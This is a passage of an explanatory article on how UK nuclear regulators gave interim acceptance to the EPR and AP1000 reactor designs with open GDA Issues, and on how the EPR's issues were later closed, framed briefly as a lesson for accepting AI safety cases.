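# Interim design acceptance in the UK's generic design assessment of reactors, and what it implies for accepting AI safety cases with open items

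## What is generic design assessment, and what does it decide?

In generic design assessment (GDA), the United Kingdom's nuclear regulators review a new reactor design before it is tied to a site. The process is voluntary. A company that wants its reactor built in Britain, called the "requesting party", requests and pays for the review and supplies the documents. The regulators assess the design in stages and then publish their opinion of it. They began the first assessments in July 2007. In December 2011 they accepted two designs, the EPR and the AP1000, but only on an interim basis, with a list of safety issues that the designers had to resolve before construction could start.

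The question of whether to accept a safety argument with known gaps now also applies to artificial intelligence, because developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write safety cases. The reactor assessments are a well-documented example of regulators dealing with such gaps.

### The two regulators and their reasons

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain and judges whether a plant is safe and secure. The Environment Agency assesses the plant's environmental effects, mainly from radioactive waste, discharges and water intake. The two regulators run a joint office for GDA so that a requesting party deals with one set of correspondence.

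GDA began before ONR existed. In 2007 the Nuclear Directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of safety at work, carried out the assessments. A government review in 2008 recommended a separate nuclear regulator, and HSE set up ONR as an agency in April 2011, when the first assessments were almost over. ONR became an independent body in 2014 under the Energy Act 2013, as the UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022* records. Documents from before 2011 therefore refer to HSE where later ones refer to ONR.

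ONR's main power comes from the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, under which nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a site licence. The regulator may attach conditions to the licence in the interests of safety.

The regulators devised GDA during 2006 because they expected applications for new power stations. The government approved a new generation of nuclear power stations in January 2008, according to NucNet's *All Four Reactor Designs Pass Initial Tests, Say UK Regulators*. The regulators had traditionally assessed a design while licensing a particular site. Assessing designs earlier let them raise objections while the reactor was still on paper and changes were cheap. One assessment could also serve a whole fleet of identical reactors, and investors would learn the regulators' view of a design sooner.

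The Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency's *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes* (2010) acknowledges that an early review has to work without full design details. These did not exist when GDA started and would still not exist when it ended, because companies normally settle many of them while buying equipment and building. GDA assesses a safety case that sets bounds on the key safety parameters, and whoever later completes the design has to stay inside those bounds. Since some details would always be missing, the regulators had to decide which ones could wait.

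### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear inspectors use the term for all the documents that set out this argument. For a reactor not yet built, the main document is the pre-construction safety report.

Inspectors expect to be able to follow a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, gives the example of a claim about nuclear fuel, which sits in sealed metal tubes where fission produces radioactive substances. The claim is that the fuel keeps those substances in during normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate. An argument for this might be that the tubes fail only above a certain temperature, and that the cooling systems keep them below it in each of those faults.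 The evidence would then include calculations of the fuel temperature, reports that validate the computer code behind the calculations, laboratory tests, and the operating record of similar fuel. A weakness can enter at any level. For example, the argument can fail even though the calculations are right, because the designers missed a fault.

ONR's inspectors expect a safety case to identify its own weaknesses and explain how any outstanding issue that is significant for safety is being or will be addressed. They also expect less of an early case than of a late one. At the start of design, the case is mostly a statement of claims, principles and future intent, but by the time the plant operates it should contain fully developed arguments and evidence. A missing test report is therefore much more serious the day before a reactor starts up than during a design review.

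### The standard the case has to meet

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call this reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. An employer has to make an improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. British law sets no single level of risk at which a designer may stop making improvements, and keeping within the legal limits on radiation doses is not enough to meet this duty. In practice, a designer has to explain why it did not reduce risks further. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), inspectors expect the safety case for a plant that departs from good engineering practice to show why following that practice would be grossly disproportionate.

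To judge such explanations consistently, inspectors use the Safety Assessment Principles, published expectations that cover areas including engineering, fault analysis and radiation protection. For the first assessments they used the 2006 edition, which HSE had benchmarked against International Atomic Energy Agency standards. ONR issued a new edition in 2014 and has since put another out for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Most of the principles are not law. A requesting party may propose another way of reaching the same level of safety, although conforming makes acceptance easier. The core demands for a reactor are that the operator can shut it down, cool it afterwards and contain its radioactivity, even after equipment failures, human errors, fires, floods, earthquakes or an aircraft crash.

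Inspectors check only a sample of the detailed evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the detailed design assessment of the Electricité de France SA* (2011) reports that, for the EPR, the requesting party had supplied over 3,500 documents by the end of 2011, and the regulator had asked over 1,600 formal questions and used more than 23,000 person-days. To choose what to examine, the inspectors wrote a plan for each technical area, drew on what they had learned in earlier steps, and made sure to include the systems for shutdown, cooling and containment.

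When regulators accept a design on this basis, they infer the quality of the parts that inspectors did not read from the parts that they did. The inference is only as reliable as the requesting party's work is consistent, which is presumably one reason why the regulators also examined its quality assurance arrangements. Under the regulators' own 2010 guidance, an assessment counts as "meaningful" only if they have received enough information to assess every relevant technical area, and have examined it thoroughly enough to reach a balanced judgement on the whole design.

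### The four steps

GDA originally had four steps, but the regulators have since reduced them to three. The dates below come from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the detailed design assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company LLC* (2011).

| Step | Dates | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July to August 2007 | Preparation: explaining the requirements and agreeing how the regulator would recover its costs |
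| 2 | August 2007 to March 2008 | Overview of the main safety claims, in search of anything that could rule the design out |
| 3 | June 2008 to November 2009 | Review of the reactor's systems and of the arguments behind the claims |
| 4 | November 2009 to December 2011 | Detailed review of the evidence, by sampling |

Steps 2 to 4 therefore examine the safety case's claims, then its arguments, then its evidence, and each step takes more work than the last. Assessors should find a fatal flaw in the concept in Step 2, when a small team has spent a few months on the assessment, but they may not find a flaw in the evidence until Step 4.

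During the assessment the inspectors sorted their concerns into three grades. They used a Technical Query to request clarification or a further document. They raised a Regulatory Observation when a significant matter needed more justification, and listed in it the work they expected from the requesting party. They raised a Regulatory Issue when a matter was serious enough to prevent the successful completion of GDA if unresolved. To keep the design stable during the review, the regulators also required the requesting party to freeze it at an agreed date, the design reference point, and to put later changes through a control procedure. For the EPR that date was originally the end of 2008.

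The process took over four years, longer than the regulators had planned. ONR said this was because it had too few staff at the start, it had spread them over several designs at once, and the requesting parties had trouble understanding what a British safety case required. It had meant to publish its conclusions in June 2011, but after the Fukushima accident that March it waited for the chief inspector's report on its lessons.

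Four designs entered the assessment in July 2007, and two left early. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited withdrew its ACR-1000 in April 2008, just after the reactor had passed Step 2. *AECL Pulls Out Of UK Nuclear Reactor Assessment* (Dalton, 2008) reported that the company was turning to its home market as demand there picked up. In September 2008, GE-Hitachi asked the regulators to suspend work on its boiling water reactor, the ESBWR. That design had also passed Step 2, and nobody has yet built one, as the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR* noted in December 2025. The regulators had not refused either design. A requesting party can stop when its business prospects change, and the assessment then stops even if questions remain.

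### The EPR and the AP1000

Two French companies, the electricity company EDF and the reactor manufacturer AREVA, developed the EPR from French and German reactors already in service. It is a large pressurised water reactor, with a net output of 1,600 to 1,660 megawatts. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, and the steam drives a turbine. The design's main safety principle is to duplicate systems and separate the copies. The principal safety systems come in four parallel sets, or trains, each in its own building, so that a fire or flood in one should leave the others working. Two concrete shells surround the reactor, and beneath it is a "core catcher", a structure to hold and cool the molten core if it escaped from the vessel. By 2011 EPRs were under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland, Flamanville in France and Taishan in China.

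Westinghouse, an American company, submitted the AP1000. It is also a pressurised water reactor, smaller at about 1,100 megawatts, but it relies on "passive" safety. After an accident a few valves open, then gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas drive the cooling. Water from a tank on the roof runs down over the steel containment vessel and carries heat away. If the core melted, water would flood the space around the reactor vessel to keep the vessel from failing. Westinghouse claimed that operators would not need to act in any design-basis accident, meaning one that the plant must be designed to withstand. The AP1000's parent design, the AP600, had been certified in the United States but had never been built, so Westinghouse had less operating experience to cite for the passive systems than EDF and AREVA had for their more conventional ones. The first AP1000s were under construction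 at Sanmen and Haiyang in China by 2011, and work on four more began in Georgia and South Carolina in the United States in 2013.

### What an accepted design still needs

A design that succeeds in GDA receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC) from ONR and a Statement of Design Acceptability (SoDA) from the Environment Agency. The DAC means ONR is confident that a company could build and operate the reactor safely and securely in the UK, on any site whose conditions fall within an assumed range, the "generic site envelope". Both documents last ten years, and neither permits construction. Under the 2010 guidance, the SoDA is advice to the requesting party and the DAC has no legal status. Allars (2012) made the same point in *An Update on the UK Generic Design Assessment process*, shortly after leaving his post as ONR's director for new nuclear build.

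Permission to build is separate from GDA and goes to a different company, the one that will own and run the station. That company applies to ONR for a nuclear site licence, and ONR then assesses the site, the type of plant and the company's organisation, which GDA leaves out. The licence does not itself authorise construction of the power station. Its conditions require the licensee to get further permission from ONR before starting significant construction, which ONR defines as placing the first structural concrete for buildings that matter to nuclear safety. The operator also needs environmental permits and planning approval, as World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* noted when the interim acceptances came out.

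The two routes can overlap. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment of the Electricité de France* (2012) gives the dates for Hinkley Point C in Somerset, the first British station to use the EPR. NNB GenCo, the project company, obtained its site licence on 26 November 2012, and the EPR received its DAC 17 days later, on 13 December. Licensing the site first did no harm because the regulators would not consider consent for safety-related construction of the "nuclear island", the reactor building and the supporting buildings around it, until the design had full acceptance through a DAC.

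Generic design assessment is voluntary and has no legal force, and licensing law does not require a design acceptance confirmation (DAC). The review still carries weight because ONR, which issues the DAC, also controls whether the first concrete can be poured, and it had announced in advance how it would use that control. The requesting party pays for the assessment, and for the EPR, ONR's work alone cost about £32 million. In return, ONR undertakes not to reopen at the site stage what it has already assessed and accepted, unless the safety case or the design changes significantly or new developments arise.

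The undertaking covers only what was in scope. GDA deals with the nuclear island and with general hazards such as earthquakes and aircraft crashes. It leaves to the future licensee the sea wall and the cooling-water pumphouse, which differ from site to site, as well as detailed operating procedures, maintenance schedules and the detailed design of some equipment.

By 2010 the regulators could see that both remaining designs might reach the end of Step 4 with significant questions unanswered, and their original guidance barely covered what would happen then. In June that year they issued new guidance with three possible outcomes. They would give a design full acceptance if they were fully content with it, interim acceptance if they were "largely content", and no acceptance if they were not content. With an interim acceptance, they would also publish a list of the unresolved issues.

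## What did interim acceptance say, and what did it leave open?

Under the 2010 guidance from the Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency, interim and full acceptance both meant that the safety regulator was confident in the design. An interim acceptance came with a list of "GDA Issues", unresolved matters that the regulators judged significant but resolvable. The requesting party had to resolve them to obtain full acceptance. The main practical difference was that construction of the nuclear island could not begin until full acceptance.

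### The tests for interim acceptance

The regulators set no numerical thresholds between full, interim and no acceptance. They would refuse a design if they found an unacceptable shortfall in it or the submissions, but the company could then propose more work and try again.

The middle outcome, "largely content", had three tests. The requesting party had to be able to resolve every GDA Issue in good time. It also had to have an agreed resolution plan for each issue, setting out the work and how long it would take. Finally, the regulator had to be satisfied that the generic design contained no "show-stoppers", and expect none to appear.

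The guidance doesn't define a show-stopper or limit the number of issues, so designs with 31 and 51 issues could both pass. How the inspectors handled their most serious concerns gives a better idea of what the test meant. On each design they had raised a Regulatory Issue, the highest of their three grades.

For the EPR, the concern was the control and instrumentation, the electronics that run the plant and shut it down in an emergency. In April 2009 the inspectors objected that the systems were too interconnected and that nobody could substantiate the reliability EDF and AREVA claimed for the computer-based ones. The companies added a non-computer backup system, made some links between systems one-way and reduced their reliability claims. The inspectors closed the Regulatory Issue in November 2010, with work still outstanding.

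Westinghouse planned to build parts of the AP1000, including the cylindrical wall of the building that shields the reactor, from modules of concrete sandwiched between steel plates. This concerned the inspectors because the method was new and no recognised international standard existed for designing such structures. They raised a Regulatory Issue in February 2010 and closed it in June 2011, after Westinghouse had supplied more detailed calculations and compared them with laboratory tests. By then the inspectors thought the walls were probably more than strong enough, but Westinghouse had not finished proving it.

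In both cases the unfinished work went onto the list of GDA Issues. This suggests that a concern stopped being a potential show-stopper once the inspectors accepted the company's approach in principle, even if the company had not finished the work.

The regulators could also be "largely content" with a design while finding part of its safety case inadequate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Summary of the detailed design assessment* (2011) for the EPR concluded that EDF and AREVA had not presented an adequate case on human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limitations affect safety. The companies had substantiated only a very small part of their claims about operators' actions. ONR accepted this as an open item because the EPR had evolved from reactors with long operating experience, the risk calculations did not depend heavily on human error, and the companies could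 probably correct any deficiency without much effect on the buildings.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) made a similar judgement about the AP1000 in its *Summary of the detailed design assessment* (2011). Westinghouse's probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates the overall risk from equipment failures, human errors and hazards such as fire, was out of date and relied too much on work for the smaller AP600. ONR therefore commissioned an independent analysis of the gaps, which indicated that the risks were probably higher than Westinghouse had estimated but lower than those of pressurised water reactors already in service. ONR thus had its own rough estimate of how much the gaps mattered before it concluded that the reactor should be acceptable for construction and put two parts of Westinghouse's analysis on the list of issues to resolve later.

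### Resolution plans

A resolution plan was the requesting party's programme of work for closing one GDA Issue. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relied on these plans when it stated that all the remaining issues could be resolved. ONR's *UK EPR design acceptance* later described the interim documents as confirming that the regulators were satisfied with how the designers planned to resolve the 31 issues. On those issues, the regulators had accepted a plan for producing a safety argument but not yet the argument itself.

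ONR called a plan credible if it gave persuasive reasons to think the proposed work would settle the issue in a timely manner. Inspectors considered the scope of the work, the documents the company would deliver, the timetable and milestones, the methods, and the effect on the rest of the GDA documents. A promise of further analysis with no details would presumably have failed, because inspectors could not have judged the methods or known what documents to expect.

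ONR used "timely" to describe how long a plan would take, not when it would start or end. A plan for one year's work could count as timely whether the company meant to begin at once or after several years. This suited companies in different positions. Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse pauses at end of UK reactor generic design approval process* reported that when ONR published its results, EDF and AREVA were in a hurry to start building, while Westinghouse was pausing. Because "timely" didn't cover start dates, a credible plan was no evidence that anyone would carry it out soon.

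A company could use a different method from the one in its plan if it was equally effective. ONR did not commit to finish assessing the work by a given date or to agree with the conclusions, so it could accept a plan and later reject the evidence produced under it.

The Environment Agency's *Interim statement of design acceptability for the UK EPR design* (2011) reproduces two of the GDA Issues in full. One concerned keeping the GDA documents up to date as the design changed. The regulators divided it into three actions for EDF and AREVA and listed the evidence they expected for each. For the first action, this included revised design documents, independent safety reviews where applicable, and suitable checks on contractors. The companies had to deliver the documents early enough for the regulators to assess them before deciding on full acceptance. Every action also allowed the companies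 to complete it by other means if the regulators agreed.

ONR published the issues in July 2011, and with them all the resolution plans except those for the Fukushima accident, which it published in December. Outsiders could therefore compare what a company later delivered with what it had promised.

### The letters of 14 December 2011

Kevin Allars, ONR's director for new nuclear build, signed both interim acceptances on 14 December 2011. He sent one to EDF and AREVA and the other to Westinghouse, on the same terms. Each had one annex identifying the documents that described the accepted design and another listing the GDA Issues.

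The first annex tied the acceptance to particular versions of the documents. For the EPR, the main one was a consolidated pre-construction safety report from March 2011. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepted the AP1000 on an interim basis before it had a single, checked statement of the safety case. According to a footnote in ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000 Reactor* (2011), it had assessed a safety report from December 2009 together with Westinghouse's answers to its questions. Westinghouse had sent an updated report in March 2011 that was meant to include those answers, but ONR had not fully confirmed that it did and left the check to one of the 51 issues.

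The central condition was the bar on construction. In *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR Reactor* (2011), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote that its "current intent" was not to grant consent for safety-related construction of the nuclear island until EDF and AREVA had addressed all the issues to ONR's satisfaction and ONR had given full acceptance. This made the start of nuclear island construction a hold point, a stage that a project may not pass until the regulator agrees.

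"Current intent" is weaker than the language ONR used elsewhere. In its summary for the EPR, ONR wrote that no such construction "will be permitted" before full acceptance, and under the 2010 guidance full acceptance "will be required" before the regulator considers consent. ONR did not explain the softer wording in the letters. A likely reason is that its power to stop construction came from site licences, not GDA, and in December 2011 no company yet held a licence to build either reactor. ONR could announce how it meant to use that power, but the letters did not prohibit anything.

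An interim acceptance was valid for ten years, like a full one. The regulators based this period on the safety reviews that existing nuclear operators generally carry out every ten years, and would consider renewal case by case. The letters set no separate deadline for closing the issues, so a requesting party could leave them unaddressed for years as long as it did not want construction to start.

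The Environment Agency gave its own interim acceptance to each design on the same day. It had only two issues for each, both shared with ONR: updating the documents and the lessons of Fukushima. The documents mattered to the Agency because a change the designers made for safety reasons might also alter the plant's discharges or waste. The Agency's statement did not guarantee that an operator would later obtain environmental permits. In a leaflet for the public, the Agency explained that it had completed its planned assessments but that GDA was not yet complete.

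Interim acceptance had modest immediate effects for the companies, since even full acceptance did not permit construction. ONR had finished its planned assessment, and its inspectors would then concentrate on the listed issues. The companies could also show investors and customers a public statement that the rest of the design was acceptable.

ONR concluded that the EPR design had reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable, "subject to satisfactory resolution" of the GDA Issues and a much longer list of lesser matters. Future operators would still be working through those lesser matters during construction.

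### How the regulators sorted open matters

An unresolved question could be a GDA Issue, a less significant "Assessment Finding", or outside the scope of the assessment. ONR recorded 484 Assessment Findings for the EPR, more than fifteen for every GDA Issue.

| Category | What put a matter there | Who had to deal with it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA Issue | Significant, resolvable, and necessary to the decision to start building the nuclear island | Requesting party | Before full acceptance |
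| Assessment Finding | Important to safety, but not critical to that decision | Designer or future licensee | During detailed design, procurement, construction or commissioning |
| Out of scope | Regulators and requesting party agreed to leave it out of GDA | Future licensee | At the site stage |

The regulators' guidance gave an example of each kind of listed matter. Whether safety-related buildings could withstand high winds and earthquakes would be a GDA Issue, because a builder needs the answer before pouring the concrete. The need for a test programme to cover particular criteria for safety-critical equipment would be an Assessment Finding, because a manufacturer cannot test a pump it has not yet designed in detail, and the utility may not have chosen the manufacturer.

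The formal dividing line was thus the decision to start construction, and two problems on the AP1000 show how it worked. Westinghouse relied on boron dissolved in the water and on the fuel being partly used up to prevent a nuclear chain reaction in the spent fuel pool. ONR did not accept this. It wanted the fuel assemblies spaced far enough apart, with fixed neutron absorbers between them, and the problem became a GDA Issue. ONR also thought the plant had too little room for changing areas and radiation laboratories, but Westinghouse proposed putting the extra space outside the nuclear island. ONR left this to the site stage, although it was also a shortage of space in a building.

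ONR also deferred some work because the necessary information was not yet available. Westinghouse's method for analysing earthquakes was valid only for sites on hard ground. Some British sites might be softer, but nobody could do the calculation for a particular site until a utility had chosen it. ONR therefore left this to the site stage, even though the ground under a reactor affects its foundations. This moved the question from the designer's review to the licensee's, and the licensee would have to supply the calculation before ONR allowed it to build.

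ONR expected Assessment Findings to lead mostly to further evidence confirming the designer's claims. It said it would have raised most of the findings during site licensing anyway, and that raising them early gave the future operator more time. In its *GDA Decision Document for the AP1000 reactor* (2011), the Environment Agency was similarly confident that an operator could resolve the Agency's findings. But the designers had to supply published resolution plans only for GDA Issues, not for findings. For findings, the regulators relied on their normal oversight of the future licensee, which for the EPR was the company building Hinkley Point C.

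Out-of-scope items were different because the inspectors had not assessed them. The company largely set the scope through the information it supplied, but the regulators could insist on more if an omission might prevent a meaningful assessment. Some exclusions had little effect. For example, both companies left out mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, because there was no plan to use it in Britain. Others reflected unfinished work. Westinghouse planned to reconsider the layout of the AP1000's radioactive waste building, so ONR did not assess the building's structure. Staffing levels, training and operating procedures were out of scope for the EPR, so the regulators had to judge the human factors case without them.

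### The two lists

The table below shows the GDA Issues by technical topic, as ONR listed them in the letters.

| Topic | EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal hazards (fire, flooding, dropped loads and similar) | 4 | 6 |
| Civil engineering | 6 | 4 |
| Probabilistic safety analysis | 0 | 2 |
| Fault studies | 5 | 8 |
| Control and instrumentation | 6 | 10 |
| Electrical systems | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel design | 0 | 3 |
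| Reactor chemistry | 2 | 3 |
| Radiation protection | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical engineering | 0 | 3 |
| Structural integrity | 2 | 6 |
| Human factors | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-cutting topics | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **31** | **51** |

The AP1000 had more issues in most topics, though not in civil engineering. Its novel features explain only part of the difference. Westinghouse attributed many of the shortfalls on internal hazards to differences between American and British regulation, and ONR expected those issues to be fairly easy to settle. Late design changes added more issues. At the end of Step 3, Westinghouse changed the reactor coolant pumps, including the material of the casing, which helps to hold in the high-pressure water. The technical reports on the casing arrived late in Step 4, so ONR did not have time to assess the new design fully, though it thought the design was probably adequate.

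Some of the AP1000's issues would be unlikely to arise with a European design. Westinghouse had designed the plant in imperial units, and proposed to convert the drawings for British suppliers while keeping imperial bolts and steel plates. ONR objected that this plan relied on careful procedures to prevent mistakes on site, when Westinghouse could have removed the opportunity for them.

The issue totals are a poor measure of how far each design was from full acceptance. The EPR's human factors issue counts as one, although it covers a gap that ONR described as substantial. For the AP1000, ONR grouped the ten control and instrumentation issues into eight themes, and five of the ten have "adequacy of safety case" in their titles. An inspector could easily have combined several of them.

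Sorting the issues by what the company still had to produce is more informative. ONR did not classify them this way, and some fit more than one category.

**Missing evidence.** In these cases the company had not shown that a claim about its design was true. The AP1000's emergency cooling uses squib valves, which open when a small explosive charge fires. Westinghouse was still developing them during GDA. Prototype tests had gone fairly well, but ONR did not consider the justification adequate for such important valves. The EPR's designers planned to place metal samples between the core and the reactor vessel to monitor how radiation weakens the vessel's steel. The neutrons reaching the samples would have a different spread of energies from those reaching the vessel, so ONR asked the companies to justify the scheme.

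**Unfinished design.** Some open items required further design work as well as evidence. EDF and AREVA had agreed to add a non-computerised backup system to the EPR, but still had to give ONR information about its design and show that it was sufficiently different from the computer-based systems. Westinghouse had saved money and maintenance on the AP1000 by using fewer pipes and valves, but this left workers few ways to isolate and drain a section of pipe before testing or repairing it. Westinghouse had suggested freezing the water in the pipe as a routine method. ONR asked for design features that would let workers do the job safely.

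Some issues concerned gaps in the written safety case more than the plant itself. ONR was satisfied that the EPR's engineering would keep workers' radiation doses low, but the safety report did not refer to the scheme for dividing the plant into radiation zones or to the shielding calculations behind it. The thickness of the concrete walls depended on those calculations. ONR also thought the AP1000's electrical system was based on sound principles, but it asked Westinghouse to set out the claims, arguments and evidence for the system in the safety case, and to show that maintenance would not interrupt essential supplies.

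On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan and knocked out nearly all its backup power, and three reactors overheated. EDF and AREVA had already sent in their Step 4 submissions for one design and Westinghouse for the other, so ONR added one GDA Issue to each design, asking the companies how they would take account of the lessons from the accident. For the EPR, the regulators divided the issue into two actions, one on the companies' own review and the other on the reports by Britain's chief nuclear inspector. The inspector made 38 recommendations to government, regulators and industry, and didn't publish the final report until October 2011. So when ONR first listed these issues in July, neither it nor the companies knew everything the issues would have to cover.

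The issues also affected one another. ONR had otherwise found the AP1000's structures generally acceptable, but the answers on internal hazards might change the loads they had to carry. EDF and AREVA might have to revise the EPR's risk calculations after settling other matters, even though the regulators had raised no issue about the calculations themselves. A company could therefore resolve every technical question separately and still end up with a safety report that no longer described the reactor, which helps to explain why the regulators raised an issue on each design about keeping the whole safety case consistent.

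ONR traced many of its difficulties in Step 4 to late information and unclear safety arguments from both requesting parties. Many of the issues therefore concerned work that the companies could have finished earlier. Others, such as those about the steel and concrete walls, involved hard engineering questions. The regulators applied the same rule to both kinds of issue, because either kind could leave them without a sufficient basis for allowing construction.

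### The objection about the government's timetable

Even before the 2010 guidance, critics suspected that the regulators were adapting the process to fit the government's dates. In November 2009, HSE said that it might allow "exclusions", which would let construction go ahead before the companies had dealt with some of HSE's concerns, according to Common Dreams' *Designs for New UK Nuclear Reactors are Unsafe, Claims Watchdog* (2009). Jean McSorley, a consultant to Greenpeace, said in the same article that the designs would probably not be ready for final approval when the process ended.

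In *Hinkley C*, an article for *The Ecologist*, Bateman directly accused the regulators of putting off unresolved questions to keep GDA on a strict timetable. She argued that the timetable came from the government's need for new reactors to fill an expected energy gap. Her best evidence is a May 2010 report by the GDA Process Review Board, which reviewed how the assessments were run. In the passages she quotes, the board was "surprised and concerned at the level of uncertainty" among the regulator's staff about how GDA would end. Staff were considering whether to extend GDA beyond June 2011 until the companies had resolved the issues, or to finish on time and deal with the remaining generic issues during site licensing. The board warned that an extension would make a time-limited process open-ended. The regulators published their guidance the month after the report.

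Other evidence also suggests that dates mattered. World Nuclear News reported that the mid-2011 deadline was "dictated mainly by national energy security objectives", and that by about halfway through the process it was clear that some technical issues would be left over. Until the Fukushima accident, ONR had planned to announce interim approvals of both designs in June 2011, so it expected to use the middle outcome some time before its assessment ended. ONR also closed its Regulatory Issue on the AP1000's walls in June 2011 with work outstanding, although the timing alone does not show that the deadline influenced the decision. When the EPR received full acceptance in December 2012, the energy minister John Hayes told Parliament that this completed the government's own "facilitative actions" for nuclear power (Hayes, *Written statement to Parliament*), so the government evidently regarded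 the acceptance as part of its programme.

The regulators explained the open issues differently. ONR said it had "always envisaged" that some would remain at the end of Step 4, because companies often need a long time to do the new analysis, redesign, testing or research that a regulator's questions require. Its original guidance had mentioned the possibility. ONR also asked readers to see the issues as a sign of independent and rigorous regulation, not as a negative opinion of the reactors. In 2009 an HSE official had answered worries about delay by saying, "I am independent of government, and independent of industry", and that he would agree to a design only if he received the right information. After Fukushima the regulators did let the June 2011 date pass, and waited six months.

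This explains why the companies had unfinished work in 2011, but the regulators could have continued Step 4 until that work was done. The timetable is probably a large part of why they gave interim acceptance instead. It let them announce a result at about the expected time and gave the companies something to show for four years of assessment.

Despite the timetable, the regulators did not relax the condition that mattered most for safety. They ended the planned assessment but kept the generic issues within GDA, and they refused to consider nuclear island construction until the companies had resolved them. This differed from both options the review board had described, and it was stricter than the "exclusions" of 2009, which would have let building begin first. The condition remained in force even when a company was slow; Westinghouse did not obtain full acceptance until March 2017, according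 to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *AP1000 design acceptance confirmation*.

Bateman's objection is stronger when applied to the Assessment Findings, because the regulators let construction start before a licensee had resolved them all. She counted 724 for the EPR by the time of its full acceptance, including those ONR had added while closing the GDA Issues. John Large, a nuclear engineer whom she quotes, complained that the plant's final safety performance would remain unsettled until well into construction, and possibly until commissioning. ONR answered that some evidence cannot exist until a manufacturer has designed a component in detail and tested it. That is a good reason to defer a factory test, but a weaker one to defer work that the designer could have done on paper before 2011. We cannot tell from the total how many findings involved such work.

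## How were the EPR's 31 issues closed in a year?

ONR closed the first of the EPR's 31 GDA Issues on 28 March 2012 and the last on 7 December. It gave the design full acceptance on 13 December, one day short of a year after the interim acceptance. The Environment Agency also gave full acceptance that month.

EDF and AREVA had more than a year for the work, because ONR had published the issues in July 2011. Some of the answers were also nearly ready by then. Towards the end of Step 4, the companies had submitted new documents on how the foundations would behave in an earthquake, and ONR raised an issue because its inspectors had no time left to review them. On internal hazards such as flooding, ONR wanted detailed studies that the companies were still carrying out for the EPR at Flamanville in France, and the companies submitted these once they were finished. Other issues needed new analysis,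 which sometimes showed that the plant itself had to change.

### The closure procedure

The companies first delivered the roughly 450 documents promised in their resolution plans. They could revise the delivery dates, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published the new schedules beside the original plans. Inspectors then assessed a sample of the material in each technical area, as they had in Step 4. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012) reports that this phase cost about £7.5 million, out of some £32 million for the whole assessment. The £7.5 million included about £1.1 million for 16 contracts with outside specialists. One contractor independently analysed what would happen if a slug of water with too little boron reached the core, using different analysts and computer codes from the companies'.

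Inspectors asked 165 formal questions during close-out and challenged assumptions. Their challenge on internal flooding led to changes in the plant. EDF and AREVA had assumed that certain pipes more than 50 millimetres wide would leak but not break completely. ONR disagreed, so the companies repeated the analysis assuming full breaks. They found several systems whose failure could flood more than one of the parallel safety trains, which are supposed to fail independently. They proposed three modifications, including motorised valves that would automatically shut off the fire-fighting water in the space between the two containment walls.

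When the inspectors were ready to close an issue, they had to confirm five things in writing:

- EDF and AREVA had submitted everything they had agreed to provide.
- ONR had reviewed it.
- The companies had answered all the Technical Queries.
- They had identified all the relevant modifications to the design.
- The information was an adequate response to the issue.

The first four are mostly checks that the file was complete. The fifth is the judgement about safety. The inspectors presented the case to the Assessment Review Group, a panel inside ONR that reviewed and challenged their work, and only the panel could agree to closure. ONR then sent the companies a letter and published it.

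The full report explaining the decision came later. ONR had found that its assessment reports took months to review and publish, and it chose not to delay the closures for them. At the same time, it added the panel as a level of challenge beyond its normal procedure because the issues were important.

### The spent fuel pool

Used fuel leaves the reactor through an underwater tube and spends several years in the spent fuel pool, where the water cools it and shields workers from its radiation. Any opening in the pool or the compartments connected to it could let the water out. The EPR's openings were pipe connections, drain lines, doors for workers and the transfer tube. There was also a large opening at the bottom of the cask loading pit, through which operators load fuel into a cask for transport.

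EDF and AREVA had left some of these leaks out of their analysis by claiming "break preclusion", the argument that a component is so unlikely to break that the designer need not work out what would happen if it did. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Spent Fuel Pool Safety Case*, which set out the issue in 2011, objected that such a claim needs very rigorous support in Britain and that a company should not use it "to avoid making a consequences analysis". EDF and AREVA's safety case contained such support for a few components in the main reactor circuit, but not for the pool.

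ONR gave the companies three actions: identify what could go wrong at the cask loading pit and how often, add those faults to the safety case, and analyse the consequences of the leaks they had previously excluded.

In response, EDF and AREVA assumed that the openings failed completely and followed the water. They examined whether the fuel would become uncovered and overheat, which rooms would flood, and how much radiation workers would receive while making repairs. They also considered how operators could move a fuel assembly to safety if the leak happened while it was in transit. The analysis led them to propose several changes, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Close-out for the EDF and AREVA UK EPR™ Reactor* (2013) describes in its volume on the pool:

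- They moved the pool's main cooling system and its emergency water supply up to Class 1, the highest safety class.
- They added covers and standpipes to drain lines, so that a broken drain would not empty a compartment.
- They enclosed the fuel transfer tube by sealing the rooms around it, to hold any water that escaped.
- They removed the workers' doors from three compartments on the fuel's route and planned other means of access.
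- They changed the procedure for loading a cask, so that a gate separates the pit from the pool whenever the opening in the pit is uncovered.

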